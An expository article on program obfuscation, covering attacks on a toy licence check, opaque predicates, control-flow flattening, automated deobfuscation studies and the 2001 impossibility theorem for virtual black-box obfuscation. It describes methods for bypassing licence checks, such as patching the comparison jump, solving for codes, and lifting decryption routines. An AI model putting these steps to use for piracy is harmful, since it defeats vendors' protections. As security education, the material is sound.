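# Program obfuscation and the protection of released software: how ad hoc methods were broken, what theory allows, and what follows for AI systems

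## The problem: a program in its attacker's hands

Program obfuscation means rewriting a computer program so that it still does its job but is hard to understand. Software companies obfuscate the programs they sell because a customer who can read a program can also take the secrets inside it or switch off the parts that enforce payment. Virus writers use obfuscation to evade scanners. For its first decades, obfuscation had no theory behind it. Since 2001, cryptographers have also studied it mathematically, asking whether any rewriting could hide a program's secrets with the kind of assurance a good cipher gives. The same question now arises for AI models that companies ship to phones and laptops.

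Encryption protects a message from a stranger who intercepts it without the key, but a company that sells a program has to protect it from the buyer. The textbook *Surreptitious software* (Collberg and Nagra, 2009) considers encrypting the program before the sale. This fails because the buyer must be able to run the program, so at some point the program and any secret in it have to exist in readable form on the buyer's machine. A vendor can still encrypt parts of the code on disk, but the decryption keys have to ship with it, as the blog post *Cryptographic obfuscation and ‘unhackable’ software* (2014) points out.

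Two ways around this keep something out of the buyer's reach. In the first, the vendor runs the program on a server and charges for its use instead of selling it. *A Taxonomy of Obfuscating Transformations*, the 1997 report by Collberg, Thomborson and Low that gave the field much of its vocabulary, describes this as the most secure approach. Customers have only black-box access, meaning that they can choose inputs and see outputs but nothing more. Running the program remotely adds network delay, which the vendor can reduce by keeping only the valuable part on the server and releasing the rest. The second way uses special hardware. Encrypted code stays secret if it is decrypted and executed entirely inside a chip that the device's owner cannot look into.

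Without a server or such a chip, the buyer has white-box access, meaning they can read, run, pause and change the program. Researchers call this opponent a man-at-the-end attacker, as opposed to a man in the middle, who taps a line between two honest parties. According to Banescu and Pretschner's *A Tutorial on Software Obfuscation*, the attacker can inspect and alter memory while the program runs, intercept its calls to outside libraries, and simulate the whole machine in software to watch everything that happens inside. De Sutter (2025), in *A New Framework of Software Obfuscation Evaluation Criteria*, concludes that such an attacker always defeats today's practical methods, given enough time and resources. On this view, the defender can only hope to make the attack take more time and resources than it is worth.

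### What an obfuscator has to do

Banescu and Pretschner describe an obfuscator as essentially a compiler that turns a program into one with the same behaviour that is harder to understand and analyse.

"Behaves the same" is the easier requirement to define. Under Collberg and colleagues' definition, if the original program finishes normally, the new one must also finish and produce the same output. If the original crashes or runs forever, the new one may or may not stop. Only behaviour the user experiences counts, so the new program may be slower, use more memory, or write extra files in the background.

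"Harder to understand" has been far more difficult to make precise. Collberg and Nagra take it to mean that analysis costs more human time, money or computing power than before. By that standard, ordinary compilation already obfuscates, since machine code is harder to read than source code. They also admit that nobody had a model to predict how long a given transformation would delay a reverse engineer (someone who recovers what a program does, or a secret inside it, from its released form). In *Evaluation Methodologies in Software Protection Research*, De Sutter, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2023) reviewed 571 papers on obfuscation and found a clear need for better evaluation methods. Theorists instead replaced "harder" with exact definitions.

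An obfuscated program must behave the same as the original, so no obfuscator can hide a secret that the original's outputs reveal.

### A small licence check

A small example makes the attacks concrete. Suppose a vendor sells a program that asks for a four-digit licence code *x* when it starts, and contains this check:

```
f(x) = remainder of (17 * x + 5) after division by 10007

if f(x) = 1906 then start the program
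otherwise stop
```

Only one four-digit code works, 4821, since 17 × 4821 + 5 is 81,962, which leaves the remainder 1906. The program contains the function *f* and the value 1906, but not the number 4821. It is a compute-and-compare program, the cryptographers' term for a program that accepts *x* exactly when *f*(*x*) equals a fixed value *y*. Coladangelo, Majenz and Poremba (2020) study the general class in *Quantum copy-protection of compute-and-compare programs in the quantum random oracle model*.

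The numbers in this example are small so that a reader can check the arithmetic, but a real code must be too long to guess. Someone with only black-box access to this program could try all ten thousand codes, and no obfuscator could prevent that, because every faithful rewriting of the program must still accept 4821. The information an attacker can get from the program's text matters only when guessing is hopeless.

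### How an attacker reads a program

The buyer receives a file of numbers that encode instructions for a processor. A disassembler turns the numbers back into named instructions, such as "multiply" or "jump if equal". A decompiler reconstructs something like the source code a programmer would write. Both are tools for static analysis, which means studying a program without running it.

Collberg and Nagra analyze an example of 28 bytes of Java bytecode, the compact format in which Java programs ship. A disassembler turns the bytes into 18 instructions, from which the analyst draws a control flow graph, a map of which stretches of code can follow which. The program sets a variable *x* to 3 at the start, and a loop tests whether *x* is at most 3. Constant propagation, a standard technique that follows values along every path of the graph, establishes that *x* is 3 each time the test runs, so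 the result is always the same and the other branch never runs. Removing that branch and the useless variable leaves a loop that only counts to four, which further analysis could also delete.

Compiler writers developed these techniques to make programs faster. An analyst can apply them without knowing whether the clutter came from an obfuscator or a bad compiler, so if an obfuscator merely adds junk, tools for removing it already exist. Java is an easy case for the analyst, though, because its bytecode keeps enough information to make disassembly nearly trivial. In the machine code of ordinary processors, a defender can easily insert bytes that make a disassembler misread the program.

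Dynamic analysis means running the program and watching it, usually with a debugger, which can halt the program at any instruction and display or change what is in memory. A sound static analysis may miss facts, but those it finds hold for every run. Dynamic analysis gives precise facts only about the runs observed. If a variable was 42 in every test, it may still be something else on an input nobody tried.

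Symbolic execution combines features of both. The tool runs the program on an unknown instead of a number and records what happens to it as a formula. For the licence check, it would derive the condition that 17*x* + 5 leaves remainder 1,906 on division by 10,007, then pass that to an automatic equation solver, which would return 4821. No one has to read the code or restore it to a tidy form. Attackers often leave the protection in place and work around it, so De Sutter criticises the field's older vocabulary for measuring protection by how well it withstood *de*obfuscation.

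### Three ways to beat the check

Symbolic execution found a valid code because *f* is easy to invert. A vendor can prevent this attack with ordinary cryptography, without obfuscation, by choosing a one-way function for *f*, which is easy to compute but which nobody knows how to invert. If the code is also long and random, an attacker who reads *f* and the stored value still can't work out what to type.

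None of that helps against an attacker who removes the comparison. In machine code, a conditional jump determines whether the program starts or stops, and an attacker can overwrite that jump so that the program starts no matter what the user types. Collberg and Nagra describe how an attacker does this to a program with an expiry date. The attacker runs it under a debugger until the "license expired" message appears, notes roughly where in the code this happened, disassembles the surrounding code, looks for something that compares two dates, and edits it out. The attacker needs to understand only a few lines of the program.

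The vendor might respond by encrypting the rest of the program, using the licence code as the key. An attacker who removed the comparison would then have only encrypted instructions. But when a paying customer runs the program, the decrypted instructions are in that machine's memory, so a single customer could save them and pass them on.

The attacker can also reuse *f* by finding where its instructions begin and end and copying them, along with whatever they depend on, into another program. With the toy check the gain is modest, since it only lets the attacker test codes at full speed, without any pause or lock-out that the vendor built around the prompt. The gain is much larger when the function itself is valuable. *Protecting Software through Obfuscation* (Schrittwieser, Katzenbeisser and colleagues, 2016) reports that people have broken media protection this way. They took the decryption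 routine out of a licensed player, without working out how it functioned, and built it into a counterfeit player that ignored the usage rules.

### What "protection" covers

Vendors mean different things by protecting software. Some want to hide an algorithm so that a competitor cannot build it into a rival product. Governments share this worry. According to Collberg and Nagra, the US Department of Defense started a programme on protecting weapons software after a Navy reconnaissance plane made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan in 2001. To extract an algorithm, an attacker has to understand a substantial piece of code, and obfuscation is designed to make that difficult.

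Hiding a key is a narrower goal. The secret is a short piece of data, and an attacker who gets it can ignore the rest of the program. Collberg and Nagra give the example of a pay-television box with a subscriber's identifier hidden in its code. An attacker extracts the identifier and sells it online for a fraction of the subscription price, with instructions for installing it in other boxes.

Preventing an attacker from removing a check requires integrity more than secrecy. The attacker may already know what the check does, so the vendor needs the program to stop working once anyone changes it. Tamperproofing is code that detects alterations and makes the program fail. Obfuscation supports it by making both the check and the tamperproofing hard to find. If the program halts as soon as it detects a change, the attacker can trace the halt back to the detector and remove that too. Collberg and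 Nagra therefore advise making the program fail later, and in a different part of the code, than where it detects the change.

Obfuscation by itself does nothing to prevent copying. An obfuscated program is still a file, and an exact copy will run on an identical machine, so a person can duplicate it without understanding any of its instructions. For this reason, Coladangelo and colleagues call copy protection trivially impossible on ordinary computers, and *Quantum Copy-Protection and Quantum Money* (2011) adds that this holds under any assumption about the attacker's computing power. A vendor can tie the program to one machine by having it check for a serial number. The problem then becomes keeping attackers from removing the check, and obfuscation can help with that. But even if nobody could remove the check, a pirate could duplicate the entire computer with the program installed, as *Uncloneable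 Cryptography* (2022) observes.

A program delivered as a quantum state might resist copying, because nobody can copy an unknown quantum state. Coladangelo and colleagues constructed such a scheme for compute-and-compare programs, the family that includes the licence check. They proved only that, in an idealised model, a pirate fails with a probability of at least about one in ten thousand. For software on ordinary machines, the practical response to copying is to trace it. *Watermarking, tamper-proofing, and obfuscation* pairs each attack with a defence, and its defence against piracy is watermarking, which embeds a hidden mark that identifies where a copy came from.

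### Secret methods and secret keys

Cryptographers have distrusted secret methods since the nineteenth century. In 1883 the linguist August Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. The second says that the system must not require secrecy and that the enemy should be able to steal it without causing trouble. All the security should lie in the key. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*, generalizes the reasoning to say that any secret is a place where a system can break, so a system should have few secrets, and they should be easy to replace.

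A designer can calculate how much work it would take to guess a secret key, since a key of 128 random bits is one of about 3 × 10³⁸ equally likely values. If the key leaks, the owner can choose another. There is no similar way to calculate how long a secret method will stay secret. Someone capable who makes the effort might work it out in ten years or next week, and every copy already sold is then exposed.

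Computer security adopted the rule under the name of open design. Levchenko's lecture slides *Principles* (2017) reproduce the classic 1975 statement by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, who remark that it is not realistic to keep any widely distributed system secret, and this applies directly to released software. They also recorded a dissent, common among people used to military security, that even a design that does not depend on secrecy might as well stay secret. Secrecy, on this view, makes breaking in harder and especially raises the risk of detection. It also makes software on a customer's machine harder to break, but it mostly does not raise the risk of detection there, since an attacker who disconnects the machine from the network can fail repeatedly without anyone noticing.

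Kerckhoffs' rule requires somewhere safe to keep the key, and a released program has no such place because the key is in the same file as the method. Collberg and Nagra nevertheless reject the charge that obfuscation is only security through obscurity. They assume that the attacker knows every transformation the obfuscator can perform, and they keep secret only the random choices that determined which ones it applied and where. This follows the form of Kerckhoffs' rule but gives less assurance. With a good cipher, there is strong evidence that nobody can read the message without the key. There was no similar evidence that an attacker needed the obfuscator's random choices to undo its work, and the analyst who reduced 28 bytes of Java to an empty loop did not need to know them.

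## 1980s to 2005: scrambling code to confuse a reader

Software publishers tried to control programs on customers' machines well before anyone wrote an obfuscator. In the 1980s they sold games and business programs on floppy disks with a mark that ordinary copying did not reproduce, such as a sector containing a deliberate error. The program checked for the mark when it started. Hobbyists wrote copying tools that reproduced the mark, or they removed the check from the program.

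From 1996 film studios encrypted DVDs with the Content Scramble System, which relied on a decryption key hidden in every licensed player. In 1999 programmers extracted the key from Xing's player for PCs, which did little to hide it, and released DeCSS, a program that decrypted discs without a licence. The studios could have stopped that key from working on future discs, but the cipher was weak and its keys were only 40 bits long, so analysts soon found that they could compute other players' keys without examining another player.

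### The 1997 taxonomy

According to Collberg and colleagues, developers who shipped Java programs in the 1990s worried less about wholesale copying, which copyright law covered, than about theft of their algorithms. Such theft is hard to detect and expensive to fight in court. Their 1997 taxonomy described about forty transformations to counter it, sorted by the information they target.

Layout transformations remove comments, formatting and meaningful variable names, which only a human reader uses. Control transformations obscure the order in which a program does things. They insert code that never runs, merge unrelated procedures, or shuffle statements that do not depend on one another.

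Data transformations change how a program stores its values. Instead of 1906, the licence check could store 8 × 1906 + 3, or 15,251, and compare it with eight times the remainder plus three. An obfuscator can also pack two variables into one, or replace a piece of text with a function that builds it.

The taxonomy also includes preventive transformations, which target the attacker's tools. For example, a program called HoseMocha added instructions after every return statement in a Java program. These instructions did not change what the program did, but they crashed Mocha, a popular decompiler.

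Collberg and colleagues graded each transformation on three measures. One of these, potency, is how much harder the program becomes for a person to understand. They defined it as *E*(*P′*)/*E*(*P*) − 1, where *E* is a measure of complexity, *P* is the original program and *P′* is the obfuscated one. For *E* they borrowed measures that software engineers use to keep programs simple, such as the number of conditional tests or the depth of nested loops.

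Resilience is how well a transformation withstands an automatic deobfuscator. It combines the effort of writing such a tool with the time and memory the tool needs. The grades, from lowest to highest, are trivial, weak, strong, full and one-way. One-way transformations permanently delete information.

Cost is the extra time and memory the obfuscated program needs. A free transformation adds a constant amount, a cheap one an amount proportional to *n*, a costly one a higher power of *n*, and a dear one an exponential amount. These are some of their grades:

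| Transformation | Class | Potency | Resilience | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove comments | layout | high | one-way | free |
| Scramble names | layout | medium | one-way | free |
| Reorder statements | control | low | one-way | free |
| Translate code for a built-in interpreter | control | high | strong | costly |
| Merge two variables into one | data | low | weak | free |
| Crash the Mocha decompiler | preventive | low | trivial | free |

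The interpreter in the fourth row is an early form of the virtual-machine protection that a later section describes.

None of the three measures defines security. Adding the test "if 1 > 2" to the licence check doubles its number of tests, which gives a potency of 1 by that count, but any compiler will delete the added test. Collberg and colleagues introduced resilience for this reason, but they graded it against the analysis techniques they knew of, so a better tool could lower a grade. Removing comments also gets the top grade, though it leaves every step of the computation visible. None of the measures covers whether a secret stays hidden, so someone with an equation solver could still recover the code 4821 from a program that scores well on potency and resilience.

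A security definition would have to state what the attacker must not learn and cover every attack within some limit on resources, including attacks nobody has thought of. In 2001, cryptographers wrote such a definition and found functions for which no obfuscator can meet it (Goldwasser and Rothblum, 2007, *On Best-Possible Obfuscation*). Practical work continued without such a definition. Lifshits (2005), in *Guaranteed Slowdown, Generalized Encryption Scheme, and Function Sharing*, complained that almost every aspect of program protection still lacked strict models.

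Collberg and colleagues expected an obfuscated program to stay secret only until someone built a good enough deobfuscator. They thought a vendor would be safe if it released new versions faster than attackers could build deobfuscators, but that a vendor whose trade secret had to outlast several releases should keep the code containing it on a server.

### An opaque predicate in the licence check

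An opaque predicate is a condition whose value the obfuscator knows in advance but an analyst has to work out. Many control transformations depend on one, because code that never runs needs a condition in front of it that looks as if it might be met. The product of two consecutive whole numbers is always even, since one of the two is even, so an obfuscator could rewrite the licence check like this:

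```
if x * (x + 1) is even then
    r = remainder of (17 * x + 5) after division by 10007
otherwise
    r = remainder of (23 * x + 9) after division by 10007

if r = 1906 then start the program
otherwise stop
```

The second formula is a decoy. An analyst who mistook it for the real one would solve it and get 2693, which the program rejects. Constant propagation does not reveal which formula the program uses, because *x* is whatever the user types.

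Still, this predicate is weak, because an analyst only has to consider even *x* and odd *x* separately. Collberg and colleagues used a similar one, that *x*²(*x* + 1)² is always a multiple of 4, and conceded that the theorem provers of 1997 could handle it. *Opaque Predicates*, a manual page for the academic C obfuscator Tigress, still uses a similar grading, in which "trivial" means that an ordinary compiler removes the predicate by itself.

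An attacker can also skip the proof, run the program many times, and note every condition that always comes out the same. Some genuine conditions, such as a check for leap years, also come out the same in testing, so the attacker replaces a suspect condition with its usual value, runs both versions on the same inputs, and compares the outputs. Collberg and colleagues suggested linking predicates in pairs to hinder this. One predicate adds a huge number to a counter and its partner subtracts it, so removing only one makes the counter overflow and the program fail.

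For stronger predicates they used pointers, which are variables that hold the memory addresses of other data. The obfuscated program builds two separate linked structures and keeps moving one pointer around inside each. The two pointers can never be equal, but to prove this, a tool must track what each might point to throughout the program. Theorists had proved that doing this exactly is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most theorists believe that no efficient method solves every case of an NP-hard problem.

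Another proposal used the Collatz conjecture. The program picks a random number below 2³², then repeatedly halves it if it is even or triples it and adds one if it is odd, until it reaches 1. Nobody had proved that this loop always ends, so a tool that required a proof could not determine whether the code after the loop would ever run. The vendor could use the loop safely because people had checked every starting number up to 7 × 10¹¹, but an attacker could rely on the same check.

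### Flattening the licence check

Control-flow flattening hides the order in which the pieces of a program run. The obfuscator cuts the program into blocks and numbers them. After each block, execution returns to a dispatcher, which reads a variable and jumps to the block with that number. The original licence check becomes:

```
state = 2
repeat, choosing one line by the value of state:
    0: stop
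    1: if r = 1906 then state = 3, otherwise state = 0
    2: r = remainder of (17 * x + 5) after division by 10007, then state = 1
    3: start the program
```

A control flow graph of the original shows a calculation, then a comparison, then two possible endings. In the flattened version, the dispatcher leads to all four blocks, so the graph no longer shows which runs first.

*Software Tamper Resistance* (Wang, Hill and colleagues, 2000) proposed flattening to protect monitoring software on computers that intruders might already control. In the simple version above, an analyst can read the next number directly from each block. Wang and colleagues therefore made the blocks fetch it from an array, and added decoy code that appears to overwrite the array through pointers. They estimated from tests on three benchmark programs that flattening half of a program's branches would make it about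 four times slower and nearly twice as large.

### Hardness arguments and Appel's reply

Wang and colleagues regarded obfuscation without a measure of complexity as ad hoc at best. They proved that determining exactly where a program's computed jumps can go is NP-hard when the program uses pointers freely.

The proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard NP-hard problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each with three alternatives such as "*a* is true, or *b* is false, or *c* is true", and the question is whether some choice of truth values satisfies every clause. Wang and colleagues showed how to turn any such formula into a program:

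1. The program stores the address of a function *f*₁ in a memory slot.
2. For each variable in the formula, it takes one of two branches, which set pointers to represent "true" or "false".
3. For each clause, it takes one of three branches, one per alternative. If the chosen alternative is false, the branch overwrites the slot with the address of another function, *f*₂. If it is true, the write lands somewhere harmless.
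4. At the end, the program's jump goes to whatever address the slot holds.

The slot can still hold *f*₁ at the end only if some choice of truth values makes at least one alternative in each clause true. A tool that could always determine the jump's possible targets would therefore solve 3-SAT.

Wang and colleagues also described a way around their own defence. An attacker who learns the starting value of the dispatcher's variable knows which block runs first. Simulating that block gives the number of the next one, and so on through the program. Each block needs to be simulated only once, so the work grows in proportion to the number of blocks. To counter this, they suggested adding equivalent blocks and choosing among them at random during execution. They tested resistance only by working through one analysis algorithm by hand on a single program and running another tool on toy programs.

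Appel (2002), in *Deobfuscation is in NP*, replied to the argument that a predicate built on a hard problem makes deobfuscation hard. Appel's attacker knows the obfuscator *F* and lacks only the key *K*, the random choices that *F* made. Given an obfuscated program *P*, the attacker can guess a source program *S* and a key *K*, run *F* on them, and check whether the result is *P*. If *F* runs quickly, and *S* and *K* are not vastly longer than *P*, the check is quick too, so deobfuscation is in NP. It is therefore decidable, unlike many similar questions about programs, such as whether a smaller program does the same thing, which no algorithm can answer in every case.

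Appel acknowledged that this argument gives no practical tool, because it includes no method for guessing well. It would also apply to most ciphers, since an attacker can guess and check their keys, and nobody considers them broken for that reason. But it means a designer cannot rely on undecidability to show that an obfuscation is secure. The designer would need evidence that finding *S* and *K* is hard for the programs and keys that actually occur, and neither Wang's theorem nor the pointer-based predicates provided it.

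### Hard problems with easy instances

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so a problem can be NP-hard even though nearly all the instances anyone meets are easy. Factoring, which is not known to be NP-hard, also has both easy and hard instances. Half of all whole numbers are even, so finding a factor of a random number is often trivial. Cryptographers multiply two large random primes because nobody knows how to factor those products efficiently on ordinary computers. Wang's theorem covers programs built to encode a difficult formula. A flattened licence check doesn't encode one, and its four block numbers are easy to follow.

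Sheridan and Sherr (2016), in *On Manufacturing Resilient Opaque Constructs Against Static Analysis*, tried to close this gap by generating predicates that are hard every time, using random 3-SAT formulas with six clauses for each variable. At that density a formula almost certainly has no solution, so it should evaluate to "false" when the program fills in random truth values. With *n* variables, the chance that it evaluates to "true" is (7/8)⁶ⁿ, or about 1 in 2^(1.16*n*). An earlier theorem implies that proving such a formula unsatisfiable by resolution, a standard method of logical deduction, requires an exponentially long proof.

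Sheridan and Sherr then broke their own construction. Their attack checks that a condition has the form of a 3-SAT formula, that its variables look randomly chosen, and that it has at least six clauses per variable. If so, it deletes the branch without proving that the formula has no solution, because formulas of that kind almost never have one. Sheridan and Sherr put the chance of deleting a branch that could run below 6 in a million.

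They suspect that every scheme of this type has the same flaw. An obfuscator has to produce hard problems whose answers are known in advance, which limits it to a family of problems that an attacker can learn to recognise. Zobernig, Galbraith and Russello (2017) similarly found in *When Are Opaque Predicates Useful?* that most published predicates are easy to tell apart from the conditions programmers write. Tung and Harris (2020) still called detection an unsolved problem in *A Heuristic Approach to Detect Opaque Predicates that Disrupt Static Disassembly*, because designers can build predicates in so many ways. The two views are compatible, since an attacker may be able to recognise each known family but have no method for detecting new ones.

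### The first automatic reversals

By 2005 researchers were testing how much obfuscation a program could undo. Simple static and dynamic analyses had removed most of the predicate-based obfuscation that Debray's group had studied earlier. Flattening had seemed harder to break, so Udupa, Debray and Madou (2005) chose to study it in *Deobfuscation reverse engineering obfuscated code*.

Udupa and colleagues implemented three versions of flattening from Wang's 2000 dissertation, *A Security Architecture for Survivability Mechanisms*, the source of the technique. They tested these versions on ten programs from a standard benchmark collection, including the compiler gcc and the compression tool gzip. Basic flattening increased the number of apparent links between blocks more than fiftyfold on average. In one chess program, the number rose from about 12,000 to 4.3 million.

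They undid basic flattening in two ways. One was to give each block its own copy of the dispatcher. In the licence check, block 2 always sets the state to 1, and block 1 sets it to 3 or 0. With a shared dispatcher, constant propagation merges these values, so it cannot determine which block runs next. In the copy that follows block 2, the state can only be 1, so the analysis deletes the other exits. This method removed over 99% of the links that flattening had added, though it took hours.

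The other method expressed the arithmetic along each path as equations and inequalities, then used a solver to check whether any input could satisfy them. It recovered the original control flow of all ten programs exactly, taking 7 seconds to 21 minutes per program.

The two stronger versions were harder to undo. In one, the calling function put the block numbers into an array at a random position, and in the other, decoy blocks wrote misleading values through pointers. Static analysis alone removed nothing from either. Udupa and colleagues then ran the programs, recorded which links they used, and propagated constants along those links only, restoring any branch that the analysis could not rule out. This removed about 73% of the added links in the array version and 78% in the pointer version. Functions that never ran during the tests counted as complete failures, so better test inputs might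 have raised both figures.

The recovered programs were not always accurate, because in the pointer version the method also deleted genuine links. These errors averaged 0.06% of all links in the flattened program, but flattening had enormously increased the number of links. The method wrongly deleted almost 400 links from the smallest program, which had only 799 before flattening. Udupa and colleagues tested only their own implementation of flattening, with no other protection. Cloakware, which sold a commercial obfuscator, combined flattening with other components, and the researchers expected such combinations to affect their results.

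Flattening still defeats some tools. In *Assessing the Effectiveness of the Tigress Obfuscator Against MOPSA and BinaryNinja*, Altamura, Bragastini and colleagues (2025) applied the basic form to 51 small C programs. Mopsa, a static analyser that works on source code, produced useful results for 45 of the original programs, and for 36 of those it gave the same answer after flattening. Most attackers start from compiled code, though, and there flattening was more effective. Binary Ninja, a commercial decompiler, failed to reconstruct the source of nearly all the flattened programs from their compiled versions because it could not work out where the dispatcher's jump table ended.

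## 2001 to 2007: what secure obfuscation would mean, and what is impossible

Neither the potency scores of 1997 nor the NP-hardness proofs that followed defined what an obfuscated program must hide from an attacker. Cryptographers already had a way to define this for encryption, and in 2001 seven of them applied it to programs. In the full version of their paper, *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2010), Barak, Goldreich and colleagues define an ideal obfuscator, prove that no obfuscator can meet that definition for all programs, and propose a weaker definition that their proof does not rule out.

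Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman had hoped for such an obfuscator in 1976. They proposed public-key encryption before anyone had a working scheme, and suggested that a "one-way compiler" might provide one. The user would take an ordinary encryption program with a secret key inside, make it incomprehensible, and publish it. Anyone could then encrypt messages, but only someone who knew the key could decrypt them.

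### Comparing the attacker with a simulator

Under the ideal that Barak and colleagues called virtual black-box (VBB) obfuscation, the obfuscated code is no more useful to an attacker than a sealed box that runs the program. Their formal definition compares an attacker who holds the obfuscated code with a simulator, an algorithm that has only black-box access to the program. The obfuscation is secure if, for every efficient attacker, some efficient simulator can learn about as much.

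Formally, an obfuscator *O* must meet three conditions for every program *P*. The new program *O*(*P*) must compute the same function as *P*. Its size and running time may exceed those of *P* only polynomially, meaning by at most a fixed power such as the square or the cube. And for every efficient attacker *A* there must be an efficient simulator *S* such that, for every *P*:

```
| Pr[ A(O(P)) = 1 ]  -  Pr[ S^P(size of P) = 1 ] |  ≤  ε(size of P)
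```

Here *S*^*P* means that *S* can run *P* but cannot read its code. The error ε must be negligible, meaning that it eventually falls below the inverse of every polynomial in the program's size.

In this definition the attacker outputs a single bit, the answer to a yes-or-no question such as "Is the first digit of the licence code a 4?" A stronger definition would let the attacker output anything, including the obfuscated program itself. The simulator would then have to write an equivalent program using only queries. Wee proved in *On Obfuscating Point Functions* (2005) that an obfuscator can meet this stronger definition only for functions that can be learned exactly and efficiently from queries.

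### Functions that anyone can learn

Those are also the functions that no obfuscator can protect. Suppose the licence program displayed the remainder of 17*x* + 5 on division by 10,007 instead of only comparing it with 1906. An outsider who knew the modulus could enter 0 and see 5, then enter 1 and see 22. The difference is 17, so two queries reveal the whole formula. An obfuscated version would have to return the same answers, so this limit holds under every definition that requires the obfuscated program to behave like the original.

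Functions that can be learned from queries easily meet the VBB definition. The vendor can run the learning algorithm, which only makes queries, and publish the program it produces. That program reveals nothing that queries wouldn't, so it meets the definition without protecting the function. Learning from outputs also limits the protection of AI models, as a later section describes.

Obfuscation can be useful only for functions that are hard to learn from queries. Barak and colleagues showed that some of these functions cannot be obfuscated even under the one-bit definition.

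### A program that tests other programs

Their proof starts with two small programs that share two secrets, *a* and *b*, each a random string of *k* bits:

```
Lock(x):    if x = a then output b, otherwise output 0
Tester(P):  if P(a) = b then output 1, otherwise output 0
```

Lock resembles a licence check that releases a string when someone types the right code. Tester takes another program as input, runs it on *a*, and reports whether the result is *b*.

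Suppose a vendor obfuscates both programs and releases them. The attacker runs the obfuscated Tester with the obfuscated Lock as its input. The obfuscated Lock still maps *a* to *b*, and the obfuscated Tester still checks for that, so the output is always 1. The attacker gets this result without understanding either program or knowing *a* or *b*.

If the vendor replaces Lock with Blank, a program that outputs 0 on every input, the same attack gives 0 unless *b* happens to be zero, which has a 1 in 2^*k* chance. So the attacker can reliably tell whether the package contains Lock or Blank.

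A simulator can only query the programs, so it cannot reliably tell the two cases apart. When it queries Lock, it sees only zeros unless it happens to try *a*, just as it would with Blank. It can send programs to Tester, but it doesn't have Lock's code to send, and a program it writes itself maps *a* to *b* only by luck. Each query succeeds with probability 1 in 2^*k*. If *k* is 128, a simulator that makes a million queries has a chance of about 1 in 3 × 10³² of noticing any difference. It must therefore answer 1 about equally often in both cases, while the attacker answers 1 almost always in one and almost never in the other. So no simulator can match this attacker, which violates the definition.

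The argument does not depend on how the obfuscator works. Black-box access to a function only lets someone learn its values at chosen points, whereas a program for the function, however garbled, is a short and complete description of it that other programs can take as input.

To turn this into a result about a single program, Barak and colleagues combine Lock and Tester using a switch. The combined program acts as Lock when the switch is 0 and as Tester when it is 1. The attacker makes a copy with the switch fixed at 0, then runs the original with the switch set to 1 and gives it the copy as input. Tester needs a time limit because a program it receives might run forever. The limit can be long enough for the obfuscated Lock to finish, because the definition caps how much an obfuscator may slow a program down.

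### The extra step for circuits

Theorists usually model programs as circuits, which are fixed networks of AND, OR and NOT gates with a set number of input bits. This should make obfuscation easier, because every input has the same known length. It also stops the attack just described, because the combined circuit would have to take an obfuscated copy of itself as input, and that copy is longer than the circuit's input.

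Barak and colleagues get around this by letting the attacker submit Lock one gate at a time. They replace Tester with a circuit that contains a secret encryption key and performs three operations:

- It gives out the bits of *a* in encrypted form.
- It accepts two encrypted bits and the name of a gate, such as AND, and returns the gate's output, also encrypted.
- It accepts *k* encrypted bits and, if they decrypt to *b*, outputs *a*.

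An attacker who has any circuit for Lock starts with the encrypted bits of *a* and requests the encrypted output of each gate in turn. The last outputs are an encryption of *b*, which is Lock's output on *a*. The attacker submits this encryption and receives *a* unencrypted. Each request involves only a few encrypted bits, so the size of the obfuscated circuit no longer matters.

A simulator can also obtain the encrypted bits of *a* and combine them as it likes. But it has no circuit that computes Lock, so it can't evaluate Lock on the encrypted bits, and Lock accepts only unencrypted inputs. As long as the encryption is secure, the simulator never learns which input to try.

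A third component lets an attacker who has found *a* rebuild the vendor's original source code, because when given *a* it outputs a full description of the testing circuit and one more secret. Barak and colleagues put the time for this at roughly the square of the obfuscated program's running time.

The encryption in this construction requires one-way functions, which most cryptographers believe exist, though nobody has proved it. Barak and colleagues could drop this assumption for obfuscators that run efficiently, because such an obfuscator would itself provide a one-way function. The encryption would then exist too, and the attack would defeat the obfuscator.

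### What the theorem rules out

The theorem rules out a single obfuscator that gives VBB security to every program. If one-way functions exist, such an obfuscator is impossible even when it has unlimited time, needs to hide only one bit, or may produce programs that occasionally err, as long as errors are rare on every input.

Restricting the obfuscator to simple programs barely helps. If factoring is hard, the counterexample can be implemented by constant-depth circuits of threshold gates, which test whether enough of their inputs are 1. It is roughly as complex as a pseudorandom function, a keyed function whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. Much of cryptography relies on pseudorandom functions, so a class of programs too simple to contain the counterexample would also exclude many of the programs that cryptographers most want to protect.

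The theorem also rules out Diffie and Hellman's suggestion as a general method. Barak and colleagues construct a private-key encryption scheme that is secure in normal use, but anyone who holds a program that encrypts with the key can recover the key. They also construct a digital signature scheme with the same weakness. It adds two items to each ordinary signature: the output of an unobfuscatable circuit on the message, and the signing key masked by a secret that depends on that circuit. People who see only signatures cannot compute the secret, so the key stays hidden. Anyone who holds a program that signs, however obfuscated, can rebuild the circuit, compute the secret and unmask the key.

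Barak and colleagues proved that for every obfuscator there is some program it fails to protect, which leaves open whether some programs can be protected. They describe their counterexample as somewhat contrived and note that programs might still be unintelligible in some other precise sense. Many people have nonetheless taken the theorem to prove that all obfuscation is futile. The Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin summarized it more accurately in 2026, according to Unchained's *Vitalik Buterin calls obfuscation the final boss of cryptography*. He said the 2001 result ruled out an ideal form of obfuscation and pushed cryptographers toward a weaker one, which they can now achieve in theory but not at a usable speed.

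The theorem has little bearing on commercial products. VBB security concerns what an efficient attacker can learn at all, whereas a vendor who flattens a program's control flow hopes to delay the attacker by some weeks. The theorem does not rule out such a delay. The fact that VBB security remains possible for some programs also does not support the security of a product that comes without a proof.

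### Password checks

The best-studied programs that the theorem leaves open are point functions, which output 1 on a single input *p* and 0 on everything else. A password check is a point function, and so is the licence check, which accepts only 4821. Unix systems have long stored a scrambled form of each password instead of the password itself. To check an attempt, the system scrambles it the same way and compares the results.

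A program that accepts only one secret input *p* is easy to obfuscate with provable security in an idealised setting where everyone can consult the same truly random function *R*, known as a random oracle. The program stores *R*(*p*) and accepts *x* when *R*(*x*) equals the stored value. Because *R*(*p*) is random and unrelated to *R* at any other point, the stored value is useful only for testing guesses of *p*.

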